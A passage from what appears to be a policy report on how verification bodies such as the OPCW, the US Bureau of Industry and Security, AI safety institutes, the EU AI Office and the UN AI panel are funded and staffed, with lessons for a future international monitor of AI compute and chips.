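Companies accept these visits partly because the rules restrict what inspectors can learn. At plants in the last two groups, inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. They check that the plant matches its declaration and shows no sign of listed chemicals. In *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the agency's deputy director-general explained that its confidentiality policy exists because the inspections are intrusive. A state has to disclose enough to show that it is complying, and the agency has to protect what it receives.

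One technical protection is a "blinded" mode that inspectors can use when they analyse a sample. The software compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, which keeps the company's own recipe hidden. This working example of what Daley called filterability is encouraging for anyone designing a compute monitor.

The method doesn't transfer easily to AI chips, though. Chemicals leave residue in pipes and drains, so inspectors can sometimes find out what a plant made weeks earlier, but they can't tell what a chip did last month unless someone kept records. Inspectors would also have no library of forbidden computations to check against, because a training run above a compute threshold does the same arithmetic as one below it, only more of it.

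Any OPCW member can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared plant at short notice, and the organisation's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. This right is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft AI treaty, under which either the United States or China could block a visit on its own. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### How the money ran out

The agency's budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which members owe €80.0 million as assessed contributions (OPCW, 2025). The members approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, an increase of 15%, but they raised verification funding by only 3%.

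The first warning came in March 2026, when Fernando Arias, then the director-general, told the council that the year's inspection plan might not be feasible. He attributed this mainly to worse security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries, rather than to unpaid dues. He also said that late payments in 2025 had forced the agency to take €3.0 million from its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, and that it had narrowly avoided taking more that November.

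Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, took over at the OPCW in July. By October the agency had received less than 65% of the year's dues, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн*. The source is weak, but the figure fits later official figures. Members were already paying late in November 2025, when the OPCW budget decision called on 32 states in arrears to pay immediately or propose a payment plan.

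On 23 November Dallafior told the members' annual conference that about €20 million, a quarter of the budget, was still missing. All divisions were to pause operational activities from 1 December and review their plans for 2027, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. The €8 million reserve was already gone. In an email to staff the Friday before, Dallafior had blamed the agency's "largest payer" without naming it. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* quotes the arms control expert Gregory Koblentz, who said the United States had paid only 20% of its roughly €17 million share by October.

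On those rounded figures, the United States still owed 80% of €17 million, or €13.6 million. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) lists its exact assessment as €17.6 million, which puts the debt at €14.1 million. Both amounts are far larger than the whole reserve.

| | Amount | Days of regular budget spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve | €8m | 36 |
| American debt in October | €14.1m | 64 |
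| All unpaid dues in November | €20m | 90 |

If the United States still owed €14.1 million in November, all the other members together owed about €5.9 million. The reserve could have covered those ordinary late payments from nearly two hundred governments, but not the shortfall from one large payer holding back most of its dues.

However, the American figure is a month older than the total. If the agency had received just under 65% of its dues in early October and 75% by late November, about €8 million arrived in between, and some of it could have come from the United States. On 24 November the State Department declined to comment on specific payments and said it cared about both the agency's mission and the efficient use of its budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*.

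The timing of the crisis was predictable. If the agency spent its regular budget evenly over the year, at about €6.7 million a month, €60 million in dues and €8 million in reserve would run out in early November. Relative to its budget, that reserve was larger than the one-month fund that the nuclear agency's members are still discussing.

As of 5 December there was no public sign of a further American payment. Dallafior had also warned that operations could stop from 1 January, so that the agency wouldn't take on commitments it couldn't pay for (Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026)). Stopping operations in January would be much more serious than a pause in December. If the 210 inspections for 2026 were spread evenly, a December pause would mean 17 or 18 fewer inspections, or possibly a smaller loss if teams had worked ahead of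 schedule. If the suspension lasted into spring, the agency could not complete the 241 inspections planned for 2027.

Even if the United States pays everything in the last days of December, the money will come too late for the work it was meant to fund. The agency records such money as a "cash surplus", which builds up mostly because dues arrive too late to spend. The surplus for 2023 was €3.4 million. Much of it reflected planned work that the agency didn't do, though someone reading only the final accounts could mistake it for careful budgeting.

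### Syria and the limits of earmarked money

Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the following year the agency had verified the destruction of Syria's declared weapons. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons anyway. After Assad's fall in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Of the 26 problems the agency had found in Syria's declarations, 19 were still open in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been part of the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in a year.

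Arias called Syria the agency's "most complex and resource intensive file," yet members have never put most of its cost into the regular budget. When they created a team in 2018 to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria, they relied on voluntary contributions to fund it, according to C&EN's *Effort to eliminate chemical weapons gets budget amid difficult talks* (2018). This had a political advantage because governments that disliked the work didn't have to pay for it.

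In November 2025 the members confirmed that donations should remain the main source of funding "insofar as sustainable". They also set up a special fund for the Syria mission, which South Korea welcomed as the first such fund in a proposed budget (Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 13* (2025)). The fund received €438,498, about 0.5% of the 2026 budget. This money came from the 2023 surplus, which was partly the result of late payments that year.

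Several donors have been generous. Britain has given £3.5 million since Assad fell (FCDO, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Denmark gave more than €800,000 in November 2026 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Denmark contributes over €800,000 to OPCW missions in Syria*), nearly twice its regular dues for the year. Spain added €300,000 two weeks later (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*).

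None of this money rescued the agency, because donors had tied it to particular purposes. El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* says the November gifts from Germany and Spain were restricted in this way. In March, the agency also had €4.8 million left in a fund for Ukraine, which it can't use to pay salaries in The Hague.

The earmarked money did not fully protect the Syria mission either. Dallafior's December pause included deployments to Syria and training, both of which donors partly fund. A donation can pay for flights and armoured cars, but the mission also needs inspectors, analysts and laboratory staff, many of whom depend on the regular budget. A donor who wants to protect one mission may therefore do more good by contributing to the agency's general costs, although that is harder to explain to voters.

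At the first year's rate, visiting the remaining 80 or so locations would take another four years, and a one-month pause would delay only one or two visits. The greater danger is that evidence disappears in the meantime. In August 2025, former members of the weapons programme told the agency about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors couldn't go until late January 2026 because the area wasn't safe, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a local scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them.

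Poor security caused that delay, but a lack of money could do the same damage and would also interrupt work that was going well. Syria and the agency destroyed 42 munitions in August, and in late November a Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a timetable to finish inspection and destruction, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. The agency could hardly promise dates while it was unsure of its budget for January.

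### A laboratory that donors did pay for

Voluntary funding has also produced a clear success. The agency asked governments to help pay for a new Centre for Chemistry and Technology just outside The Hague because its old laboratory was too small and out of date. More than fifty countries and the European Union gave around €34 million, against a target of about €33.5 million, and the centre opened on 12 May 2023. Six months earlier, the project was on time and on budget, according to C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022).

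Between October 2025 and March 2026, the agency held 13 of its 30 inspector training courses and six events for national experts in the building, and a visiting fellow began research on toxins there.

A laboratory appeals to donors because it has a known price and a completion date, each government can make a single contribution, and nobody has to decide which country to accuse. Less attractive projects are harder to fund. After protesters broke into the agency's headquarters in December 2021, it needed €6 million for better gates, fences and alarms. The Netherlands pledged €1 million, most of the rest came from old surpluses, and construction was not due to start until the end of 2026.

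Running costs are even harder to raise from donors, because they never end. The budget for 2026 and 2027 has no separate line for the new centre. If running it each year costs 5% to 10% of its construction price, which is only an assumption, the annual bill would be €1.7 million to €3.4 million, or 2% to 4% of the regular budget. To the extent that members' dues cover this bill, one member's late payment can leave the centre underused, even though donors paid for the whole building.

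Governments could probably raise the money for a compute monitor's secure laboratory in the same way. But a chemistry laboratory stays useful for decades, while AI chips go out of date within a few years. The monitor would have to ask its donors for money repeatedly, or cover the cost of replacement chips through its members' dues from the start.

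## Tracking exported AI chips with national agencies and shared funds

The nuclear and chemical agencies check compliance with treaties that nearly every country has joined, but no such treaty covers AI chips. The closest thing to compute monitoring today is export control, in which one government decides who abroad may receive its technology and then tries to find out whether the goods went where the buyer said they would. The United States does most of this for AI chips because American companies design most of the best ones.

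The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, tracks exported AI chips. It has records of who applied to buy which chips, what exporters shipped, and what its officers found on inspections. A register under a future treaty would probably start from records like these and those of the chip makers. But a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas needs no export licence, and neither does one that Huawei makes and sells in China. BIS could therefore help a joint body most with chips in countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and least with chips in the United States and China, which have the most.

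### A licence, a shipment and a check

To send a controlled chip abroad, an exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts about 30,500 applications for goods of every kind, with an average wait of 62 days. The rules change often. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, but in January 2026 it began deciding case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

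When the goods leave, the exporter files an electronic shipping record. BIS then visits a small sample of buyers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which dealt with exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, sets out the process in five steps:

1. A specialist in the United States searches shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky shipments and proposes a check.
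2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit with the local US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the buyer's premises, looks for the goods and asks how the buyer uses them.
4. The specialist records the result and a supervisor approves a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't tell, perhaps because nobody could find the company.
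5. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist puts the buyer on a watch list. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

BIS can visit a buyer before granting a licence, but it rarely does. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. The other 97% took place after the goods had left, so a check is more likely to stop a smuggler's later orders than the first one.

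### About a dozen officers abroad

BIS officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of those checks. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), which gives an average of about 135 checks each, or more than one every two working days. The staffing estimate for a compute inspectorate allowed 12 person-days for each data centre visit. At that rate, 12 officers who each spent 120 days a year in the field could make only 120 visits in total, so BIS checks must be much quicker. An officer can confirm that a server is there, but would hardly have time to count the chips in a large data centre, let alone find out what they are computing.

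Several figures for officers abroad are in circulation, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Period | Officers abroad | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2022 and 2023 | 11, plus one analyst | In post |
| June 2025 | 12 | In post, with a plan for 30 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 25 | Starting point for the 2027 budget request |
| November 2026 | About 12 | Agents in post, according to press reports |
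| Fiscal 2027 | 65 | Requested |

The figure of 25 comes from *FY27 BIS Budget*, July testimony to a House committee by the head of BIS, Kessler (2026). The later, lower figure comes from *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (RedState, 2026), a partisan site's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. BIS may have money for 25 posts abroad and have filled about half of them, or the 25 may include staff who aren't agents.

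The officers' locations also matter. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted officers in nine foreign locations and found that one officer covered Australia and all of South-East Asia, which is central to chip smuggling.

At home, BIS has fewer than 200 special agents. According to RedState's summary, BIS sent some of them to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited serious threats against the secretary. It said it had increased the number of agents, but gave no figures.

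Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. Kessler told the committee that enforcement was "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Any agency head asking for money has a reason to say this, and the request itself is for much less than that, since it would only a little more than double the unit's staff.

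BIS hasn't worked out how many people it needs, so the number is hard to estimate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a lot (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025). BIS officials said unstable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

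The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (2026) would provide $414.2 million, 92% of the request. But a copy of the bill dated 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year, was still marked as a draft, so the $235 million for 2026 remained the last full-year sum that Congress was known to have approved.

Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties totaled $324 million in 2025, nearly three times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but only $16 million in 2024. A few big cases account for most of the difference, and Applied Materials alone agreed to pay $252 million in February 2026. Fines are also an odd measure of a monitor's worth, since the agents would collect none if every exporter obeyed the rules.

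### How many chips get past the checks

BIS's annual report doesn't give the number of AI chips legally exported, or the number of the 1,840 checks that concerned chips. The large deals with Gulf states give some idea of the scale. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), published by a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Chavez expected the licences to require activity logs and give the United States a right to inspect.

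Inspecting those chips wouldn't take many people. The first phase of the largest planned campus in the UAE is meant to hold about 100,000 chips. If all 500,000 went to sites of that size, quarterly visits to the five sites would take 240 person-days a year at the earlier standard, which two inspectors could do. Even if sites that large took five times as long to inspect, ten inspectors would be enough.

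Smuggled chips are much harder to track. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, that equaled roughly a quarter of the computing power China obtained through legal imports and its own production. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which shows how little outsiders know about the smuggling. If a joint body relied on export records for its register, the register would be wrong about several hundred thousand chips from the start.

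The smuggling may be concentrated in a few large schemes. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in South-East Asia. One of the three, a Super Micro co-founder, has denied the charges. At about $31,000 a chip, that sum would buy at most 80,000 chips, so four schemes of that size would account for Epoch's low estimate.

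Checks in China itself have been few and often badly followed up. In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* counted 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, about 0.007% of 9.3 million exports. The percentage makes BIS look worse than it should because, as BIS pointed out in its reply to the Russia audit, most American exports are outside its authority, and many, such as farm goods, are harmless.

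BIS's handling of the 642 checks is more damaging. It had left 99 of them open in its computer system for months or years, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists hadn't added the Chinese parties to the watch list. Managers learned of these problems from the auditors.

More officers would not have fixed every failure. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers. BIS opened an investigation in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. BIS did not add the company to the Entity List, which restricts foreign firms' access to American technology, until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit.

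In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, former officials blame their superiors, and one source describes 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips that the department cut back after meetings with the company. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation of interference "completely false". The sources are anonymous, so their account of the motive deserves caution, but public records show that BIS added no company to the Entity List between 9 October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision. On 20 November, the inspector general opened a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

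### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle one. BIS used to tell companies that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed that.

Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the data centre gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 16,000 units, so the limit equals about 750 H100s.

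Enforcing this rule requires finding out who is using the chips, which takes customer contracts, usage logs and enough time to read them. Satellites can't pick out 750 rented chips in a data centre of 50,000, and an officer who confirms that the servers are still in the building doesn't learn who is using them. The rule can also apply to chips that have been running for years, if the owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer.

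BIS has left much of the initial checking to companies. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This means the government needs fewer staff, but someone still has to check whether the companies' records are true.

The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the UAE, with exceptions for some American or preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Someone has to review each licence. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis of the 2027 budget request, noted that nearly all the new money would go to enforcement and none was aimed at the existing licence backlog. The request includes 38 engineers and technical experts who would help with licensing decisions, but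 their main job would be to support enforcement cases.

There is no public sign that BIS got extra staff to carry out the rule. A regulation can't appropriate money for the work it creates, and the 370 additional enforcement positions were still a request when the rule took effect. BIS's annual report mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026 without giving a number, but that hiring began before the rule existed.

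The rule may also be legally weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so it has to staff and defend a policy it didn't draft.

### What a location check can establish

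Chips can report their own position, which would spare officers many trips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is one system that does this. A common design for such checks relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a question to the chip, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the question and answer each have to cover the distance once, so:

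greatest possible distance in km = 150 × response time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key.

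Location checks would catch many smuggled chips cheaply. They can't help much with the November rule, because a chip in Malaysia returns the same result whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken or unplugged. Someone has to inspect it in person, so a large programme of location checks could increase the demand for inspectors.

Nvidia's system is a condition the company sets for its customers. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, was meant to make location checks a legal requirement. As introduced, it would have had the Commerce Department require them on exported advanced chips, and exporters would have had to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere other than its intended location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, including some on advanced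 chips.

Under either approach, the seller runs the checks and the government relies on the seller's reports. A joint body could instead run its own servers in a few dozen cities, which would cost very little. It would still need chip makers to provide a way to verify each chip's signature, and national authorities to follow up when a chip stopped responding.

### Pax Silica and its money

Governments that want to pool this work already have a limited forum in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. In its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members recognise the importance of cooperating on enforcement of their "respective policies", which leaves each country with its own rules and inspectors.

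On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the technologies and infrastructure that members want to protect, calls protecting them "a shared endeavor", and resolves to set up working groups. It doesn't require members to report how many chips they have, admit inspectors or pay anything.

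Three days later, the five working groups were still only proposals, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), and members had discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months. One group would deal with supply chain cooperation. If it got members to compare their export and import records for AI chips, it would be collecting declarations, which is the cheapest part of a joint monitor's job.

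Trust among the members is limited, though. Within about a day of Singapore and the UAE signing, BIS released the rule that imposed new licence requirements on chips bound for both countries. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, also does not want to build an inspectorate. In June he called the initiative "not another international bureaucracy", as quoted in NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*.

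The US State Department has announced two sums of money for the group. In March 2026 it said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, factories and semiconductor supply chains. In June Helberg said the United States was "committing $50 million" to PaxPass, a system for verifying AI-related cargo that would start in Panama. The system would compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records so that customs officers could concentrate on suspicious shipments and let trusted ones through.

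Bureaucracy Times, a website that covers federal agencies, tried to trace both sums in its article *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). It couldn't establish that Congress had appropriated any of the $250 million or that the State Department had spent any. Companies had eight days in August to apply for the Panama project. The public listing allowed up to $50 million per award but gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. By 17 November the site had been unable to confirm a recipient, though an award might not have appeared in public records yet.

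| | Proposed | Appropriated | Spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, fiscal 2026 | | $235m | Year ended in September; no final figure published |
| BIS, fiscal 2027 | $450m requested, $414.2m in the Senate bill | Senate bill still a draft on 12 November | |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250m | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Panama cargo project | Up to $50m | None confirmed | No award confirmed by 17 November |

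The two Pax Silica sums total $300 million, more than BIS's whole budget for 2026, but most of the money is for mines and factories. Even if all of it arrived, very little would go to monitoring. The Panama project would involve verification, but the large publicly known smuggling cases ran through South-East Asia.

### Can better targeting replace staff?

If a few schemes account for most smuggling, BIS might do better to choose its checks more carefully than to make more of them. The Russia audit supports this. Eight specialists chose the checks by searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack", and kept track in spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, most didn't mention using the official guidelines, and none carried out a risk assessment.

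BIS's software was built to track investigations. It can't combine data from different sources or suggest which shipments to check. It also can't alert supervisors to overdue checks, which is part of the reason 99 checks in China and Hong Kong stayed open for so long. Adding automatic alerts would cost far less than posting an officer in Beijing.

The same audit also contains good evidence that BIS needs more officers. The table shows the checks related to Russia and Belarus.

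| Fiscal year | Checks | Unfavourable | Unverified | Share with a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 174 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
| 2023 | 502 | 36 | 65 | 20% |

The share of bad results rose slightly when the number of checks nearly tripled. It should have fallen if specialists had already been visiting most of the suspicious buyers in 2022. BIS evidently still had buyers worth visiting, and even more checks would probably have found more problems. Part of the rise may be due to smuggling to Russia, which probably increased after the United States tightened its controls in February 2022. An unverified result also doesn't prove a violation.

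Better targeting would also produce more leads, and Kessler says enforcement staff already have more than they can handle. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argued in a letter on the budget that BIS needs both more officers and modern technology, which fits this evidence better than choosing one or the other. Software could take over much of the searching that specialists do in Washington, but an officer would still have to visit a company's address in Hong Kong to check that the company exists.

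New systems would also need to be much more secure than the old ones. When the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General staged a test attack on BIS's export control networks, BIS lacked the tools and procedures to detect it. Members of a joint body would be reluctant to send lists of their chips to an agency with such weak security.

Automated tools also depend on the budget. When the auditors recommended a study of the cost of automated targeting, BIS replied that the study was unnecessary because work on the tools had already begun, "pending available funding".

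## AI safety institutes and the United Nations AI panel

The international bodies that governments have created for AI since 2023 can't send someone to look for a chip, as the Bureau of Industry and Security can, because governments gave them other work. The network of AI safety institutes develops ways to test models, and the UN's scientific panel assesses published research. Among the bodies in this section, only the European Union's AI Office can legally require a developer to say how much compute it used to train a model. The others are still useful evidence of how governments pay for shared work on AI when no treaty obliges them to.

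### A network with a coordinator and no common fund

An AI safety institute is a government team that tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom announced its institute in November 2023, and the United States set one up the same year. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has a similar institute but isn't a member.

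At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year.

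The network's coordinator has a much smaller role than a secretariat would. The British announcement mentions no joint staff, membership fee or common fund. Neither does *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AI Security Institute's account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. Members pay for their own staff, who represent their own governments at meetings. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US centre, said the centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

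Members completed three joint tests between late 2024 and July 2025, mainly to find out whether different institutes get matching results. They first ran the same tests on one model in several countries, then moved on to other languages and to AI agents. In Seoul, they presented their first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model's best performance, keeping records and making results comparable. The French institute published a separate paper on what evaluators should prioritise when time, compute and staff are short. The paper recommended starting with light tests to see whether anything deserves a closer look.

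This document is a modest output for two years, but it is useful because two institutes that measure the same model differently can't agree on whether it has passed a capability threshold. States that counted training compute differently would have the same problem with a compute threshold, so a compute monitor would need a similar document for its declarations to be meaningful.

### What Britain and the United States spend

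The British institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. The article doesn't give the period the money covers. The American centre's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or £60 million, a year. At that rate £360 million would last six years, so it almost certainly covers several years.

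Older comparisons have a similar problem. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) compares a British budget of £100 million with an American one of $10 million, but the £100 million was start-up money rather than a yearly budget. The American figure hasn't changed since.

Sixty million pounds for 100 people is £600,000 each, but most of the staff earn £145,000 or less. Much of the money must therefore go to other things, such as computing, contractors and the more than £15 million in research grants that the AI Security Institute advertises. The count of 100 may also leave out some staff.

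The institute depends on companies for access to their models. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model for safety, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their top models. It can find that a model is good at hacking without knowing whether the developer used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP to train it.

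The American centre has been renamed twice in three years, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its $10 million in funding is about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026) asking for more.

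The Institute for Progress (IFP) put the centre's working budget at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan spread over two years. It then estimated the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre. By its estimate, a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do every task would cost up to $84 million.

The IFP's assumptions can be used to estimate roughly how many people each budget would pay for. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 and adds 10% for other overheads, then another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. On that basis, $84 million would pay for about 185 people and $5.7 million of computing. The present $15 million would pay for about 33 people. The IFP wants Congress to spend more, so it has some reason to propose high figures, but its top figure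 is close to what the British institute already receives.

The administration requested a larger sum, $27 million, for fiscal 2027, along with 34 new posts for AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). If all 34 went to the centre, they would roughly double the staff it can afford. The same request would cut the parent agency's total budget by more than half.

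Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the committee also advanced a bill to write the centre into law. The bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, and House Republicans hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January. Even if the bill passed, the centre might not get the money, because Congress normally has to appropriate authorised funds in a separate act.

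The centre also has problems that more money would not fix. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its safety research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). They would report to the national cyber director and Michael Kratsios, who had told the Security Council that the United States would accept no global control over AI. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring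 the centre more influence and perhaps more funding.

Both outcomes are possible, but the other nine members of the network have no say in which one occurs. They never had a right to the American results, so they could not formally object when the centre stopped publishing them.

### The office that can ask for compute figures

Unlike the British institute, the EU's AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, and the office had more than 125 by 2025. That is more than the British institute has, but many of them work on robotics, research funding or innovation policy rather than supervising models.

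Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It must also keep technical documentation that states the training compute and energy use, and provide the documentation on request. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can demand access to the model itself, including its source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

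The AI Office already collects declarations about training runs and has some power to check them. But it has no register of chips, so it can't compare the compute a company reports with the compute it owns. The EU AI Act also covers only models that developers put on the European market. If a Chinese or American company trains a model and keeps it for its own use, or builds it solely for an army, it doesn't have to tell the office.

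The office's funding is also more secure than that of the institute network or the UN panel. Its running costs come from the EU budget, which member states are legally bound to fund. One government can't reduce the office's income by paying late, although member states could still collectively decide to understaff it.

### Forty experts and a borrowed staff

The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies with a single resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who summarise existing research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days.

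The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restricts the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military AI. The Assembly asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, but it does not require member states to pay anything extra.

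The panel first met in March 2026, held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day retreat, and released its first report on 1 July. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. The UN's existing resources were evidently not enough, since the acknowledgements describe these as donors "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

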